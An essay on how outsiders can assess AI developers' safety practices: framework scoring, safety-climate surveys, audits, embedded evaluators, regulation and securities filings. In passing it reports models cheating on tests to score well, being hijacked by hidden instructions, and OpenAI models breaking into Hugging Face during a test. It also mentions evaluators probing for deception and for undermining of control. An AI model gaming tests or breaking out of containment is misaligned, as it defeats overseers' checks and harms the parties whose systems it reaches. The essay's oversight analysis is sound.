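*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) relies only on companies' safety frameworks, not on speeches or interviews. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

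Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (the framework meets the highest standard). A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published their reasoning and the passages that support it, so readers can check the score themselves. The Index doesn't publish this much detail about its experts' grades.

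Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the strictness of the benchmark doesn't fully explain the low scores. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

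Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind hedged more.

Companies may also fail to keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them. Anthropic's 34% applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

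### Reading culture from a document

The governance criteria include "risk culture", which covers the example set by leaders, staff awareness of risks, and whether people feel able to speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA got 75%, mainly for describing how it makes attention to risk part of daily work, and xAI and Anthropic each got 50%.

A sentence in a framework can show that the company made a promise, and employees can cite it when a manager ignores that promise. The promise may also have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear.

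But the sentence doesn't show that anyone behaves that way. In July 2026 the Index's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two assessments cover different periods, but that finding would have surprised a reader who took xAI's 50% as a measure of its culture. Amy Edmondson's research on nursing units is a better-documented warning against judging culture by written policies, since units in the same hospital presumably shared those policies but differed greatly in openness.

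### Asking the people who do the work

Other industries measure safety culture by asking employees. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 Israeli factories, asking how much their managers cared about safety and whether careful workers got ahead. The factories' scores largely agreed with the judgement of experienced safety inspectors. Such questionnaires measure what researchers call "safety climate", employees' shared impression of how much safety really counts.

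In a typical study, researchers ask workers how much they agree with statements such as "my supervisor overlooks the rules when we are behind schedule". They check that members of the same team give similar answers, average each team's answers, and compare the averages with accident records.

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have tested whether the scores predict accidents. Sharon Clarke (2006) found a weak link overall, but a consistent one in studies that measured safety climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies and found that the correlation with accidents and injuries was about −0.39 for a group's safety climate, but only about −0.14 for one person's impression of it. Squaring these figures shows that safety climate is associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents for groups and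 2% for individuals. A team's shared view is therefore much more informative than a single worker's, though it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted future injuries, probably because people lower their opinion of a workplace after someone gets hurt. The best single predictor of injuries was workers' view of management's commitment to safety. Predictions grew weaker as the period for counting injuries grew longer.

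Most of these studies count common injuries, but people worry about AI developers because of rare disasters. In March 2010, consultants from Lloyd's Register surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig for its owner, Transocean. They judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but workers also told them that they often saw unsafe behaviour, and some said they feared reprisals for reporting problems. The rig exploded the next month, killing 11 people. Anyone who read only the favourable overall judgement would have missed the workers' warnings.

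No published study appears to have compared safety-climate scores with incidents at AI developers. The questionnaires would need new items, such as whether engineers stop a training run when an alarm goes off.

### Audits with access to the inside

The assessments of public documents can't draw on information that developers keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use such information to check developers' safety claims. Auditors would examine the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions, and would interview staff. They would publish their conclusions without revealing the confidential information behind them, as financial auditors do.

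The proposal covers the whole organisation to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where someone examines one part of a system and judges the whole by the result. For example, a model may pass every test while the company secures it poorly, or it may cause harm inside the company before release.

Since some audits would be much more thorough than others, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's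 honesty.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They suggest that auditors list the assumptions behind every finding and treat the finding as expired when one of them stops being true. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, reassess after a release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

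Money is a harder problem, because an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a company can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. Some of Brundage's coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate developers and stand to benefit from more demand for audits. Their argument therefore deserves careful examination, though few others are likely to know as much about what auditors need.

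### How far the embedded evaluators have got

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". The investigation of the Hugging Face breach a month earlier had shown why this was needed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

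Evaluators had tended to test finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking embedded evaluation work, but OpenAI's own account supports the argument, since the company partly blamed its training for the incident.

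Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can redact limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is an improvement on the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, where all 12 companies got 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

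The same terms do not apply to every evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more doubtful choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and has run a joint business group with the firm since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

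OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to control them.

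Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet the pledge.

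OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a favourable report means little if readers don't know what the assessors could not look at.

It is too early to say how well embedding works, since Apollo's four months of it will run into 2027. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up is a promising start, because one employee would have struggled to produce it.

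### What the law requires

Developers have admitted evaluators voluntarily so far, and the law requires less than many people assume. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure.

The European Union goes further. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a developer can't simply refuse.

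In the United States, the White House accord of September 2026 committed six companies to using outside auditors but has no legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors. A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, before an auditor has found anything. The paper also describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release. None of the bills had become law by early December.

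### Statements that investors can sue over

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Mowshowitz mentioned that day in *AI #195*. The listing gave outsiders a new kind of evidence, the documents for the share offering. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such documents contain a false or misleading statement about something important, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

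The law protects statements of opinion more than statements of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. Investors might have a case if a prospectus said "we believe our safeguards are adequate" but omitted that the company's own testers had concluded the opposite.

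A developer has reasons to play down danger in its advertising, but in a prospectus it has reasons to list every danger its lawyers can think of, because a warning protects it if it is later sued. Careful and careless companies will therefore both warn that their models could cause serious harm, so the warning is almost no help in telling them apart. Specific facts, such as the training delay that Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus, are more useful.

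Legal liability does not guarantee that companies tell the truth, and penalties often come too late. In January 2019 a dam at a mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused the owner, Vale, of misleading investors about the safety of its dams and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates for them. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. Anyone who had trusted its filings and safety certificates before the collapse would have been misled.

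### The methods compared

Outsiders can avoid the problem of access by testing released models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it covers how often models cheat to score well and how easily hidden instructions hijack them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, one of the worst results, but its Gemini 4 Argon resisted hidden instructions better than any other model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, months after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. These results can help a customer choose a model, but they aren't enough to judge the company that made it.

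| Method | What assessors observe | Who controls access | How a company can game it | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public documents, survey answers, news reports | Mostly the company | Publish good policies and reassuring statements | Within months, since editions come out twice a year |
| Framework scoring | Written commitments | The company, which writes the document | Add specific promises and ignore them | At the next revision |
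| Audits and embedded evaluators | Internal systems, records and staff | The company, by contract | Narrow the scope or choose a friendly auditor | Days or weeks for models, longer for governance |
| Safety-culture questionnaires | Employees' accounts of daily work | Usually the employer | Put pressure on staff or publish only good results | Gradually, as staff and managers change |
| Securities filings | Facts and risks that matter to investors | The company, under threat of lawsuits | Use vague wording and list every possible risk | Within months, apart from prompt reports of some major events |
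| Tests of released models | A model's behaviour | Anyone with access to the product | Train the model on similar tests | At the next release |

The July 2026 Index and the framework study rank the five companies that appear in both in almost the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind trading places. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains and both assessments depend on what the companies publish. A developer that writes well about safety will therefore tend to do well in both.

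### Has any rating predicted what happened next?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether these ratings predict later incidents or broken commitments at AI developers. In a discouraging result from another field, Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker (2010) found that commercial ratings of American companies' governance predicted later trouble, such as shareholder lawsuits, far less well than the rating firms claimed.

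A crude check of the Index gives the opposite of the expected result. The break-ins that became widely known in 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the four highest-ranked companies. Four companies picked at random from the nine would have a 1 in 126 chance of matching the top four. This doesn't mean that high grades cause break-ins, because the highest-ranked companies also have some of the most capable models, test them heavily, and may be more likely to look for incidents and admit them. Broken pledges show the same pattern, since only a company that has pledged to pause can break that pledge.

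The July edition is harder to test fairly because it used evidence only up to 3 June, more than five weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, graded C+, because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. According to ITPro, California sued the company in November, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't refute the grade, because a company can test its models for many dangers and still contain those models badly during the tests.

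A proper test would fix the ratings in advance and then compare them with the companies' incident rates on similar work, corrected for how many incidents each company detects. With only nine companies, the correlation between the two rankings must usually reach about 0.7 for statisticians to rule out chance. If the Index predicted incidents as well as safety climate predicts accidents in other industries, a single year's results would probably be hard to distinguish from chance. Several editions would help, but only if the companies and the indicators stayed much the same.

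### What one insider can still add

Defenders of insiders can fairly object that these assessments are slow and mostly need the company's consent. An assessor who relied on published policies would have missed OpenAI's secret exit agreements, for example, but the company began to change them within days of one journalist's report.

The institute accepts much of this. It credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed, and it uses such reports as evidence. For instance, Meta's written whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks in the Index, but the experts thought the company undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising Meta. Without that single case, the written policy would have given too favourable an impression.

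Company-wide assessments can also help check one employee's account. Outsiders had to wait for a reporter to corroborate Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI. Auditors with the access that Brundage and colleagues propose could have compared his claim with the company's records and checked whether other teams had the same trouble, which Leike was in no position to know.

Company-wide assessments can only do better if employees can reach the assessors safely. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, if an employee the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who is afraid of a manager is unlikely to want the company to know beforehand, and may go to a reporter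 instead.
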